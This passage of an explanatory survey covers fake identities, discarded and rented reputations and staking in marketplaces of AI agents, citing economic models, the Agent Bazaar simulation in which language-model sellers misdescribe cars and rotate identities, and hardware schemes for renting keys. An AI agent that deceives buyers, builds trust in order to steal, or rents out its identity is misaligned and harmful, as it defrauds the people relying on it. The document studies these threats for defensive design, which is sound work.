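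In SybilGuard, each participant randomly pairs its incoming links with its outgoing links and keeps the pairing permanently. A route that arrives by one link always leaves by the link paired with it, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. A newcomer sends a route of w steps through the network, and the participants along the way record the newcomer's key. An existing member does the same and accepts the newcomer if their routes cross.

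Two long enough routes within the honest region almost always cross. Routes from the fake region can enter the honest region only over an attack edge. The pairing is one-to-one, so a link can carry only one route on its first step, one on its second, and so on up to step w. Each attack edge therefore lets in at most w fake identities.

For a network of a million participants, w is about 2,000, so one misplaced friendship can let in that many fakes. SybilLimit replaces the long route with many short ones and reduces the number to around ten. Under that bound, the man with the translation service would need about ten attack edges for his hundred customers. No registry or issuer has to approve anybody.

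The defence works only if attack edges are rare, and on real social networks they may not be. Zhi Yang and colleagues (2011) studied more than 600,000 fake accounts on the Chinese network Renren and found them mixed in with ordinary users, who had accepted their friend requests, rather than tightly clustered together. The method can also mistake an honest group for a fake region if the group has few outside contacts, such as the agents of a small company in a distant market.

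It is not obvious what would count as a link of trust between agents. An agent that accepts every contact request gives attack edges away. If any past payment counts as a link, the attacker can buy one by purchasing a cent's worth of data from an honest seller. Links would have to represent something honest parties grant reluctantly, such as credit or access to an account, and most agents that meet in an open directory have no such ties. (Later methods keep the idea but use it to limit a fake's influence on a score, not its admission.)

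### Counting principals

All these schemes try to limit the number of identities, but a buyer reading ratings would only need to know which identities belong together. The freight company could then keep its five hundred agents, and the hundred fake customers would do no harm, because every buyer could see that one man ran them all.

In what Reid and colleagues call *principal binding*, the identity system ties each agent to a principal, the person it acts for, and lets others check whether several agents share a principal. A reputation system can then disregard endorsements that all lead back to one principal.

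As with delegation, principal binding is useless if the attacker can invent a hundred principals. It should therefore be combined with proof of personhood, so that each person gets one root credential and can run any number of agents under it. This also answers the objection that proof of personhood makes no sense for software, since the person takes the test and the result covers their agents. One person can own several companies, however, so credentials issued to companies are only as hard to multiply as the companies themselves.

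DNSid, a design that its developers have submitted to the IETF, ties each agent to an existing domain name. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that it comes from a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain registries, and is meant to show who is responsible for an agent. That would suit the freight company, whose customers already know its domain. It would do less against an attacker, who could get a hundred identities by paying for a hundred domains.

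Agents that are openly linked to the same principal can still cause trouble by their number. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity framework for agents, includes an attacker who creates so many agents that they use up a service's storage or bandwidth. A service that knows the agents share a principal can set one quota for all of them, though that knowledge alone does not free the storage they already use.

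Principal binding is also the most intrusive of these schemes if every seller learns the principal's name. A *zero-knowledge proof* can avoid this by letting a person prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof can include a tag that stays the same for that person within one marketplace but is different at every other. The translation directory would then see one tag on all hundred customers and count them once, without learning the man's name, and a data broker could not match his tag with those from other sites. The directory could not match them either, so a cheat it expelled would have a clean record at the next marketplace.

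Somebody still has to issue the root credentials. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of personhood schemes, points out that most digital identity systems rely for their legitimacy on traditional institutions, such as national ID offices and the companies that verify customers for banks. A corrupt or careless issuer can give credentials to principals that don't exist, much as a dishonest registrar can register chips that don't exist, and a government that issues the credentials can refuse them to people it dislikes. Accepting credentials from several issuers reduces each issuer's power, but one person may then get several root credentials.

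Agents do not yet have a credential issuer that everyone trusts. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to do so for anyone else's, which leaves out agents that people host themselves. Credentials are also hard to withdraw when no central party is in touch with everyone who might check them. Current systems deal with this by using credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

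## Does reputation restrain an agent that can discard its identity?

A good reputation brings in customers, so a seller that cheats one customer risks losing the rest. This risk deters cheating only if the bad record stays with the seller, but an agent's controller can usually drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new key within minutes.

### The cost to newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves for a simple model that if new names are free, a market can stay honest only by treating newcomers badly. Many players meet in random pairs every period, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up what any name has done,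 but a player can take a new name at any time and then looks just like a newcomer.

If names were permanent, players could refuse to cooperate with anyone who had cheated in the previous period, and almost everyone would behave. When new names are free, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could instead agree to all stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but this fails in a large population, because somebody cheats by accident in almost every period and one malicious player could bring down the whole market.

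A system of dues does survive mistakes. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates, and in a share q of periods the established player cheats. These dues have to be just high enough that nobody wants to incur them twice. A player who cheats gains 1 today and, with probability 1 − α, is still in the market tomorrow as a newcomer. If dues apply that period, he loses 2 if he meets an established player and 1 if he meets another newcomer, whom he could otherwise have cheated. His expected loss is therefore (1 − α) × q × (2 − α), which must be at least 1. When a tenth of the players leave each period, q has to be about 0.58, and the average player earns about 9.5 over a lifetime instead of 10.

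Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Established players must expect to out-earn newcomers by enough that starting again under a new identity isn't worthwhile, and the most efficient way to create this gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Restricting newcomers to tiny jobs also creates a gap, but it wastes the value of the larger jobs. For a market of agents, this suggests that a new seller should offer a steep discount, which at least benefits the buyer.

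### A worked example

The dues in that model are small because a cheat can gain only 1. To see what happens with larger thefts, suppose an established honest agent earns 1 per period and its controller values each period's earnings at 95% of the previous period's. The agent's earnings from now on are then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

The agent could instead make a one-time gain g, for example by taking payment for translations it never delivers. It would give up this period's honest earnings and start the next period under a new name.

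If customers treat the new name like the old one, the agent's future will again be worth 20 next period, or 19 today after discounting. Cheating is then worth g + 19 and honesty is worth 20, so the agent gains by cheating whenever g is above 1.

Suppose that newcomers earn nothing for ten periods. A newcomer's future is then worth 0.95¹⁰ × 20, or 11.97. Cheating brings g + 0.95 × 11.97 = g + 11.38, so an agent gains by cheating only if g is above 8.62. But honest newcomers also have to wait ten periods, and each loses 8.03 of the 20 its future would otherwise be worth.

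The same steps give the figures for other waiting times:

| Periods without earnings | Honest newcomer's loss | Gain above which cheating pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 5.30 |
| 10 | 8.03 | 8.62 |
| 20 | 12.83 | 13.19 |
| 40 | 17.43 | 17.56 |

The last column is always 1 plus 0.95 times the newcomer's loss, so each extra unit of deterrence increases an honest newcomer's loss by slightly more than one unit. No waiting time can raise the threshold above 20, because a cheat cannot lose more than all its future earnings. An honest agent with only ten periods' work would earn nothing under the ten-period rule.

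Thefts above 20 are quite possible. According to the *AgentValve* paper, the ERC-8004 reputation system sets no limit on how much a buyer puts at risk with a well-rated agent. A cautious buyer can set its own limit, but a dishonest seller can rob all its current customers at once, gaining 30 from thirty customers who each risk 1.

### An experiment with human traders

Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested how people behave when they can erase a bad record. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer could send up to 10 units to a seller. The experimenter tripled the amount, the seller decided how much to send back, and the buyer rated the seller. One version had no ratings, another had permanent ratings, and a third let sellers erase their ratings for free and appear to be new. New participants joined partway through, so buyers could not tell a real newcomer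 from a seller who had erased their ratings.

| Version | Average amount sent | Buyers' average profit on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent ratings | 7.04 | 61% |
| Erasable ratings | 6.00 | 36% |
| No ratings | 5.16 | 16% |

Erasable ratings seem to have worked better than no ratings but worse than permanent ones. However, each version had only eight groups of twelve people, and the advantage over no ratings could be due to chance.

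Buyers distrusted new sellers, but not enough to deter sellers from erasing bad records. Buyers sent new sellers 4.88 on average, compared with 3.29 for sellers with one more bad rating than good. Sellers with that record therefore gained by erasing it, and 86% did. Opportunistic sellers earned more than fair ones when ratings could be erased, but not when ratings were permanent.

Dues work only if a new identity is worth no more than one with a bad reputation. Prost (2026) makes this a design rule in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* and adds that it matters more when penalties are harsh, because people then have more reason to abandon a damaged identity. Sporas, an older reputation system, follows the rule by starting every newcomer at the lowest possible score.

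Buyers in real markets may not be that strict. Wibral cites a field experiment on eBay in which buyers paid 8% more for vintage postcards from a highly rated seller than from accounts with little or no feedback. The lower price costs an honest newcomer money, but it would hardly deter someone who plans to keep the payment and send nothing.

### Names that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a free name that its owner can't replace. They prefer this to entry fees, which can shut out poor participants and still fail to deter rich ones. Each person can get one *once-in-a-lifetime identifier* per "arena", such as a particular marketplace. Nobody has to use one, but customers distrust anyone who doesn't, so honest people choose to. From the first day, customers can trust a newcomer who uses one, because a cheat could not get a second.

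Someone has to make sure that each person gets only one. This issuer needs to know who the applicants are, but a technique called a *blind signature* keeps it from learning which name belongs to whom:

1. The applicant makes a new key pair and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. She sends the disguised key to the issuer, signing the request with a key that is tied to her real identity.
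3. The issuer checks that she has not had an identifier for this arena before, and signs the disguised key.
4. She removes the random number. What remains is the issuer's valid signature on her new public key, which she can show to customers.

If she started using the new key at once, the issuer could guess that it belonged to the latest applicant, so she should wait a random length of time.

Like the chip registry, the issuer must either be a monopoly or share its records with its competitors. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the right to issue, with a contract that fixes the fee and requires audits. They also expect most people to be very reluctant to let others use their true identities, which may be too optimistic given the paid account holders at Idena.

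A permanent name also ties an agent to its past mistakes. If a hacker takes over an honest agent and robs its customers, the owner cannot start again under a new name unless the issuer makes an exception, and the issuer would then have to judge which owners to believe.

### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

In the worked example, an established agent always earns 1. In reality, a better reputation brings more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off.

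They describe an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. Its *level* is how good the ratings are, and its *depth* is how much recent evidence supports them. Depth matters because a perfect score from three customers attracts less business than the same score from three thousand. Level and depth together determine v, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent. In the simulations, v is the square root of level times depth.

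In each period the agent chooses between two options:

- It can work honestly and keep a fee f on each unit of business. It also decides how much effort to make, which costs money now but raises its reputation level later.
- It can cheat once, taking a share θ of everything customers have entrusted to it. It then pays a reset cost and starts again with a low level and depth.

In the simplest case, reputation changes very slowly, and an honest agent with discount factor β that keeps its reputation earns f/(1 − β) over time for each unit of business it handles. An agent that cheats takes θ per unit, but only once. If θ is larger than f/(1 − β), each extra unit of business adds more to the gain from cheating than to the gain from staying honest, so a better reputation, which brings more business, makes cheating more tempting.

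Gatta and colleagues mostly use a fee of 6% and assume that a cheat can take 70%. With β = 0.95, staying honest is worth 0.06/0.05 = 1.20 per unit of business, more than the 0.70 from cheating, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. With β = 0.90, staying honest is worth only 0.60, and a better reputation makes the agent more dangerous. They suggest that β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so an agent that gets little work has less reason to protect its name.

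Even with β = 0.90, an agent stays honest while it is small. The reset cost is 0.05, and a newcomer starts with 1% of the maximum business, which gives it a future worth 0.006. For an established agent with a share v of the maximum business, honesty is worth 0.60v and cheating is worth 0.70v − 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 0.70v − 0.045. Cheating is therefore more profitable once v exceeds about 0.45. The agent would serve its customers well while it grew, then cheat them when it had nearly half the business it could ever get, with nothing in its earlier record to warn them.

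Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically. The boundary between honesty and cheating almost matched the simple formula when new information had a weight of 0.1% per period, but diverged from it as the weight rose towards 20%. Finding the boundary for fast-changing reputations therefore requires the full calculation.

They also compared a cheat who has to start again with one who keeps the old identity at a reduced score. Cheating was generally the better choice in fewer situations when the cheat had to start again, because the old identity kept the depth of its record. This problem can be serious in a marketplace that shows only average ratings. An agent with 1,000 good ratings that robs fifty customers at once still has 95% good ratings, so it may not need a new identity.

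### Stakes and slashing

A deposit deters cheating more if the market can confiscate it. Such a deposit is called a *stake*, and taking some or all of it from a cheat is called *slashing*. Gatta and colleagues model the stake as a fixed share of the agent's business. Cheating then earns less, but honest agents also lose the return they could have earned on the locked money.

The next table adds a stake to the case with β = 0.90, assuming locked money could otherwise earn 3% per period. The two middle columns are for an agent with the maximum business.

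| Stake, as a share of business | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating | When cheating pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.600 | 0.655 | Above 45% of maximum business |
| 5% | 0.585 | 0.605 | Above 69% |
| 8% | 0.576 | 0.575 | Never |
| 30% | 0.510 | 0.355 | Never |

A stake of 8% is enough here because the agent's reputation provides most of the deterrence. If the agent cared only about the current period, the stake would have to be about 61%. If these numbers are uncertain, a market might set the stake at 30% for safety, but that would reduce honest agents' value by 15%.

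Stakes work less well when locking up money is expensive. If a locked dollar could have earned a per period, locking it up forever costs a/(1 − β) in present value, while slashing costs a cheat that dollar only once. With β = 0.95, the honest agent loses more than the cheat if a is above 5%. Raising the stake can then make cheating relatively more attractive to agents with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputations change slowly, this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as a stays below the fee. They leave open what happens with larger stakes or higher costs, where locking up the money might cost an honest agent more than the agent earns in fees.

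A stake can also reduce the quality of honest work. An agent makes an effort because a better reputation will bring it more business, but more business requires a larger stake and is therefore less profitable. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an agent that is always honest, raising the stake never increases effort and may reduce it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

Their model assumes that every cheat loses the stake. In practice some cheats won't be caught, so the stake has to be larger. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, calculates the minimum stake by dividing the value at risk by the chance of catching a cheat and by the share of the stake that a caught cheat would lose. If a job puts $1,000 at risk, half of all cheats get caught, and those caught lose their whole stake, the stake should be at least $2,000. *AgentCity*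 recommends tripling the result, to $6,000 in this case, because nobody knows the detection rate exactly.

These sums exclude many honest agents. For high-risk jobs, *AgentCity* gives a minimum stake of $324,000 in its recommended set-up, before tripling. Locking up that amount costs an agent about $89 a day in lost returns. The paper acknowledges that only agents with cheap capital could rationally take such work at full stakes. Small agents could pool their money, but a pool also spreads the losses from slashing. An agent that supplied a tenth of the stake might lose only a tenth of what it would have lost alone, so the other members would need their own way to keep it honest.

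Forfeitable deposits also require someone to decide who cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees for that reason, since a fee needs no central authority to judge behavior. Escrow requires a judge too. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard that Gatta and colleagues describe, the buyer pays into escrow and an evaluator decides whether to pay the seller or refund the buyer. This greatly reduces what a seller can steal, provided the seller doesn't control the evaluator.

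### Agent Bazaar

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated a market in which one dishonest controller keeps replacing its identities. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 steps, and language models play both sides. The controller runs none, three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars are in poor condition, but it advertises them as better and writes in a different style for each identity. A buyer sees up to five listings at a time, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and can buy one car or none. After buying, it rates the seller by how well the description matched the car.

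A seller's reputation is the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the reputation of one of the controller's identities falls below 0.3, the controller retires that identity and starts a new one at 0.8.

When three of the twelve sellers were fake, their controller received less than 5% of all revenue. When nine were fake, it received 10 to 17%, depending on which of three models played the buyers. These shares are far below the controller's share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. But bids also fell from about ten per step to six. Buyers passed on more listings, and only three honest sellers were left.

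Honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations, while the fake sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. According to Karten and colleagues, the buyers did not systematically use this difference.

The restart score of 0.8 breaks Prost's rule by a wide margin, since a fresh identity has a much better score than the one the controller has just retired. If new identities started at 0.3 or lower, the controller would gain little by retiring a bad one, and its revenue would probably be lower. A low starting score would also hurt honest newcomers, but the simulation cannot measure that harm because none arrive partway through.

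The simulated controller cheats regardless of what it stands to lose, so the experiment tests how well buyers protect themselves and cannot show whether the fear of losing a reputation would keep a seller honest. With only three runs per setting, the range from 10 to 17% may reflect chance as much as differences between the models.

Karten and colleagues then gave the buyers a sceptical prompt. It included the usual price range for each quality of car, a warning that some sellers lie, and an instruction to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With six fake sellers and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, the prompt cut the controller's revenue share by roughly 30% and left the amount of trade about the same. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even. Real buyers may not have a reliable list of prices, and a seller who lies about quality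 can also charge the normal price for the quality it claims.

Training brought a smaller improvement. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewarding it for detecting fake sellers, making good purchases and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and it still bought from fake sellers 11% of the time. The detection rate moved between 87% and 95% during training, so the rise could be noise. But the rate did not end lower, even though the number of fake sellers grew from three to about seven over the same period.

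## Can an identity be sold or rented with its reputation?

A controller who wants to cheat under a trusted name can buy or rent an identity from someone with a good record instead of earning that record himself. The identity's ratings would be genuine, but they would describe someone else's work.

The owner of a well-rated translation agent can pass on its reputation in three ways. In an *open transfer*, she uses the registry's transfer procedure, and the ledger records a new owner. Under ERC-8004, the ratings stay with the identity. In a *private sale*, she hands over the private key. In a *rental*, she keeps the identity but lets somebody else act through it for a limited time or purpose.

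| | Open transfer | Private sale of the key | Rental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What an outsider sees | A new owner and the date of the change | Valid signatures, as before | Valid signatures, often mixed with the owner's own activity |
| What the customer gets | Control that the registry recognises | A copy of the key, which the seller may also have kept | Only the agreed uses |
| Who loses if the ratings later fall | The new owner | The new owner | Mainly the original owner |

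In a private sale, the buyer can't check whether the seller deleted her copy of the key. She could keep signing with it, or use it to take the identity back. The buyer could protect himself by moving the identity to a fresh address, but the ledger would record the move as an open transfer.

Rental has the opposite problem, since an owner who lends out her key may never regain sole control. She can avoid this by keeping the key, forwarding customers' documents to the renter's agent and signing whatever it returns. Outsiders cannot distinguish this arrangement from subcontracting, which is often legitimate.

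### Who buys a good name

The economics paper *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when a name changes owner. In this model, firms always trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the names with good reputations.

In a simplified example, customers pay in advance and judge a seller only by the last job done under its name. They pay 85 if that job succeeded and 65 if the name is new. Good sellers succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 50%. A seller who fails can start again under a new name.

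A seller who buys a good name earns 20 more on the next job, whether he is good or bad. After that job, the purchase no longer matters, because a good seller has a 90% chance of holding a successful name whether he bought one or started from nothing, and a bad seller has a 50% chance either way. Both would therefore pay up to 20 for the name. A good seller is more likely to keep a good name, but he has less need to buy one because he is also more likely to build his own.

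The trade can still improve behavior. An owner who plans to retire next month has little reason to treat her last customers well if her name will be worthless to her. If she can sell it, a recent failure costs her money, because prices rise after a success and fall after a failure, as *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) also found. In the example, suppose careful work costs her 5 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. Her name is worth 20 more after a success than after a failure, so taking care earns her 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, which is more than the 5 it costs. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) proves more generally that a market for names gives old owners as much incentive to work hard as young ones.

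That model also implies that making sales public can leave society worse off. One likely reason is that customers pay less when they know a name has just changed hands. The retiring owner then gets less for the name and has less reason to look after it.

Other economists are less favorable to the trade. Filipovich (2000) found that selling names in several model economies did not improve the quality customers got, and could make it worse. In Marvel and Ye's model (*Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, 2008), high-quality owners are more likely to find a buyer when they retire, but their reputations earn them less while they work. If people value later income less than earlier income, the trade leaves everyone worse off, and banning it helps when entering the market is expensive.

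In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), George Mailath and Larry Samuelson conclude that competent firms tend to buy average reputations and improve them, while inept firms tend to buy either low reputations or high ones, which they then run down. Customers already expect good work from a firm with a high reputation, so more of it hardly changes their opinion and competence adds little to the value of the name. An inept buyer can profit from those expectations until enough disappointing results accumulate. If agent markets work the same way, the recent sale of a top-rated identity is more worrying than that of a middling one.

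These models cover poor work, but a buyer of an agent's identity might steal instead. The earlier discarded-identities example, in which newcomers wait ten periods, can be extended to cover theft. An established honest agent's future was worth 20 and a newcomer's 11.97, so an honest newcomer would pay up to 8.03 to skip the wait. With a forty-period wait, it would pay up to 17.43. Rules that make newcomers wait therefore create demand for second-hand identities.

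A thief who can steal g through the name, and then start again as a newcomer, would pay up to g + 11.38 − 11.97, or g − 0.59, for it. He outbids the honest newcomer if g is above 8.62, which is also the point above which the existing owner would gain by cheating. If all controllers were alike, selling names would add no theft, because whoever held a name would face the same temptation. But an owner may be honest because she has scruples or because customers could sue her company, and a market lets her sell to someone who has neither constraint.

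### Second-hand YouTube channels

No comparable measurements seem to exist for agents yet, but some exist for social media accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 38,253 accounts for sale on eleven marketplaces between February and June 2024.

*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) examines what happened to such accounts afterwards. YouTube gives each channel a permanent identifier, much like an ERC-8004 agent number, and a channel keeps its subscribers even if its name and content change. From October 2024 to March 2025, the researchers collected 4,641 channels listed on the marketplace Fameswap and revisited each about every three days. They counted a channel as *repurposed* if its new name had no perceivable connection to the old one and its description did not mention its past.

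Researchers found 1,024 repurposed channels with a combined total of more than 193 million subscribers. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers switched from posting entertaining facts to political news. Half of the name changes came within about a month of the channel being listed for sale, which suggests that these channels had been sold, though the researchers could not confirm individual sales.

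Repurposed channels gained subscribers on average over the next twelve weeks, and grew faster than listed channels that had kept their identity. About 85% of all listed channels were still online after 200 days, and repurposing made no significant difference to that rate.

Cuevas and colleagues also report that 53% of the repurposed channels went on to show content on subjects that YouTube's policies regulate, such as politics, health and finance. Many ordinary channels cover these subjects too, so the comparison with a random sample of other channels is more informative:

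| Content | Repurposed Fameswap channels | Other channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 21.7% | 18.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Gambling | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Politics was only slightly more common, while cryptocurrency was about eight times as common. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

The marketplace is probably smaller than its listings suggest. Sellers asked $160.4 million for the YouTube channels alone, but the 1,590 sales with a public price, across all account types, totaled $1.16 million, or about $731 each. Private deals would not appear in that total.

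A subscription is weaker evidence of trust than a payment, because it costs nothing and few people would check who runs a channel before each video. A company about to spend €500 on a translation has more reason to check. But if its purchasing agent reads only the score attached to a permanent number, it is no better informed than those subscribers. (Some cheats buy ratings for an identity they already have. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007) describes a seller who spent a net $87.64 on this before offering land for thousands of dollars.)

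### Selling access without revealing the key

Selling or renting out an identity used to require a good deal of trust between the two parties, but protected hardware can remove that requirement.

A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated area of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement about which program is running there, a process called *remote attestation*. If that program creates a private key and never releases it, the key is *encumbered*, and people can get signatures from it only as the program's policy allows. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) points out that encumbered keys undermine the usual assumption that anyone who can sign with a key also knows it.

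For example, the policy could let the translation agent's owner sign anything except a transfer, and let a renter sign customer ratings until Friday. The owner and renter can both read the program and check the attestation, so they need to trust the hardware's manufacturer but not each other.

Puddu, Lain and colleagues (2019), in *TEEvil*, built an early system of this kind to show the danger. It rents out ordinary online accounts, as follows:

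1. The account owner sends her password to the protected program and chooses which actions she is willing to sell, such as "likes" but not posts.
2. The renter tells the program what he wants and sends it the payment and a deposit in ZCash, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom.
3. The program logs in through the owner's own phone or computer, so the website sees a connection from her usual device, and performs the action.
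4. Once the website confirms the action, the program pays the owner and returns part of the renter's deposit.

The prototype cast votes on Reddit from four test accounts and took about 4.3 seconds per vote, compared with 3.9 seconds without the protected hardware. Puddu and colleagues estimate that a larger installation could cast a thousand votes in under three minutes. They tested the parts separately and never ran a campaign of that size.

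The owner in TEEvil still knows her password and could undo a vote after selling it, so the program can withhold payment until an agreed period has passed. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes a wallet for blockchain accounts that generates the key inside the protected hardware, so nobody has ever had a copy. The owner can sell the whole account or rent out particular uses of it, and the sale leaves no direct trace on the ledger.

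Austgen and colleagues also put a *soulbound* token, one whose contract blocks transfers, under the control of such a key. The token came from Flashbots, an Ethereum research company. It can stay at its original address while different people pay to use that address.

Encumbering a key works well only if it happens when the key is created, because an owner who has already held the key outside protected hardware cannot prove that she kept no copy. The method therefore suits people who plan from the outset to sell. An attacker could create a thousand identities inside protected hardware, give each a respectable history, and sell them when the price is high enough.

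Later work does not need to rely on one chip. In *Crossroads* (Austgen, Vilardell and Juels, 2026), a committee of computers holds the key in pieces, and enough members must cooperate to sign anything. The system is for moving assets between blockchains. Renting out reputations is not among its stated aims, but the same method would work for that. The blockchain Oasis Sapphire has already built many of the system's components into a wallet toolkit.

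*Crossroads* treats protected hardware as optional because researchers have recently extracted secrets from such hardware and forged its attestations. These flaws also make rentals riskier, since an owner who can break into her own chip can copy the key and cheat her renters. A marketplace would be unwise to depend on the hardware being secure.

### What soulbound tokens prevent

Making an identity soulbound does not stop its sale if the token is tied only to an address. Whoever has the key controls the address and everything attached to it, including the reputation. RNWY's *Can AI Agents Fake Identity?* (2026), a post from a company that builds soulbound identities for agents, is therefore wrong about such tokens when it argues that if someone passes on the keys to a wallet, the identity does not follow and the new controller starts at zero.

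A soulbound token does prevent open transfers, which matters because a legitimate market for agents is developing. RNWY describes ERC-7857, a token standard that lets owners sell an agent together with what it has learned. Without open transfers, a buyer has to accept a key that the seller may have copied, or find an identity whose key was encumbered from the beginning. This probably discourages casual trade, but it doesn't stop a prepared seller.

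RNWY concedes that owners could still rent out a soulbound identity, but argues that they would risk their own reputation by doing so. That risk matters to an owner who plans to stay in business, but it matters little to one who is about to shut her agent down or who can earn more from rent than from honest work.

Making identities non-transferable also hurts honest owners. A firm that sells its translation business cannot pass on the agent's record, even if the buyer keeps the same model, staff and instructions. A retiring owner loses the incentive that Tadelis identified. And if a thief copies the key, the owner can't move the identity to a safe address unless the contract has a recovery procedure, which a seller could also use to transfer the identity to a buyer.

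### Flags, fading records and repeat tests

A registry that allows transfers could erase an agent's ratings whenever the agent changes owners. That would make the reputation worthless in an open sale, so anyone who wanted to sell it would do so privately. A better rule would keep the old ratings, display the transfer date and score later work separately. Customers could then decide how much the earlier ratings matter. Sellers would still have some reason to hide a sale, because a name marked as transferred would presumably sell for less.

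Giving old ratings less weight limits how long a new controller can misuse a reputation, even when the sale is secret. An identity with a thousand good ratings and no bad ones can collect 111 bad ratings before its score falls below 90%, if the score is a plain average. If the newest rating always makes up 1% of the score, the score falls below 90% after eleven bad ratings, or after three if the newest rating makes up 5%.

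But faster fading makes honest scores less reliable. At 5%, the score of an honest agent that fails one job in twenty averages 95% but typically varies by about 3.5 points either way, so it will sometimes fall below 90% by chance. Faster fading also makes a cheat's old offences disappear sooner. Fading is most useful against an inept buyer who damages a purchased reputation gradually. It doesn't stop a thief who takes thirty payments in one afternoon, because the first bad rating arrives after the thief has finished.

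Periodic re-testing has much the same limit. A customer who resubmits an old test document may notice that the translations have become worse, provided the agent can't tell the test from a real job. But a thief can do excellent work until he stops delivering, and a renter may want the identity only to praise another seller, which testing its translations won't reveal.

Looking for sudden changes in behavior would catch careless buyers. On the repurposed YouTube channels, the handle, title and description typically changed within about 36 hours of each other, and Cuevas and colleagues suggest that a detection system could use this. An agent registry could watch for a new wallet, a new description and a new web address in the same week. But honest owners sometimes change all three too, and a careful buyer would change nothing. Puddu and colleagues explain that rentals are even harder to spot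 because the owner's normal activity continues around the rented actions.

Puddu and colleagues also suggest that the platform could pose as a renter. It would order votes for a page that nobody could find without a private link, so any account that voted would be exposed as rented. An agent marketplace could do the same by paying for ratings of a service that has no real customers. The investigator would have to pay for each identity exposed, and the rental system could respond by sending accounts through several ordinary pages first. Still, undercover purchases are one of the few defences that encumbrance does not defeat, because a renter usually has to learn which identities acted for him to check that he got what he paid for.

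### Proofs of complete knowledge

A marketplace could also require each agent's controller to prove that the key is not encumbered. Kelkar and colleagues call this a proof of *complete knowledge*. It shows that somebody can use the key without restriction, whereas an ordinary signature shows only that somebody can use it for one message. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), a paper on vote-buying in online organisations, describes the proof as evidence that an eavesdropper has seen, or could have seen, the whole key.

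In one version, the controller puts the key into a program that will reveal it to her on request, and protected hardware attests that this program holds the key. Anyone who reads the program can see that she could take the key out. Another version requires so many rapid calculations with the key that she has to use a cryptocurrency-mining chip, which does not protect the key.

An encumbered wallet that gives such a proof can no longer sell exclusive rights, because its key could have leaked and no later attestation can assure a renter that it didn't. The check is therefore most useful when an identity first registers, before it has a reputation to sell.

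The proof shows that somebody knows the whole key, but other people may know it too. The owner can still sell a copy, and the buyer can then produce a valid proof of his own. She can also rent out the identity by signing messages for a renter she knows. The proof only prevents strangers from selling or renting an identity in a way that is safe for both sides. Like an ordinary signature, it does not limit how many identities one person can have.

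It also conflicts with the common practice of keeping an agent's key in hardware that will not release it, which stops a malicious web page or a dishonest employee from copying the key. The top tiers of Drake's chip registry depend on such keys. *I-HITL* (2026), a design for confirming that a human approved an agent's action, requires the phone to prove that neither the human nor the agent can export the signing key. A key that meets this requirement cannot pass a test of complete knowledge.

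Hardware-held keys can even make private sales safer for the buyer. If the key cannot leave a security token, the seller can hand over the token and the buyer knows the seller kept no copy. The hardware prevents copying of the key, but it cannot detect whether a new holder stole the token or bought it.

A marketplace could instead require the hardware to attest to its full policy and reject any policy that allows rental. But a policy that looks harmless might simply have the program sign whatever the owner's key approves. If the owner's key is itself encumbered, the rental takes place through that key, which the attestation does not cover.

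Using separate keys for the owner and the wallet, as ERC-8004 allows, seems more promising. The wallet's key could stay in protected hardware, while the owner proves complete knowledge of her own key, which can replace the wallet's. She could still rent out the wallet's key, but the renter would know she could revoke his access at any time. To maintain that assurance, the marketplace would have to require a new proof whenever the identity moved to a new owner's address.

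## How cheaply can ratings be fabricated, and how often are they?

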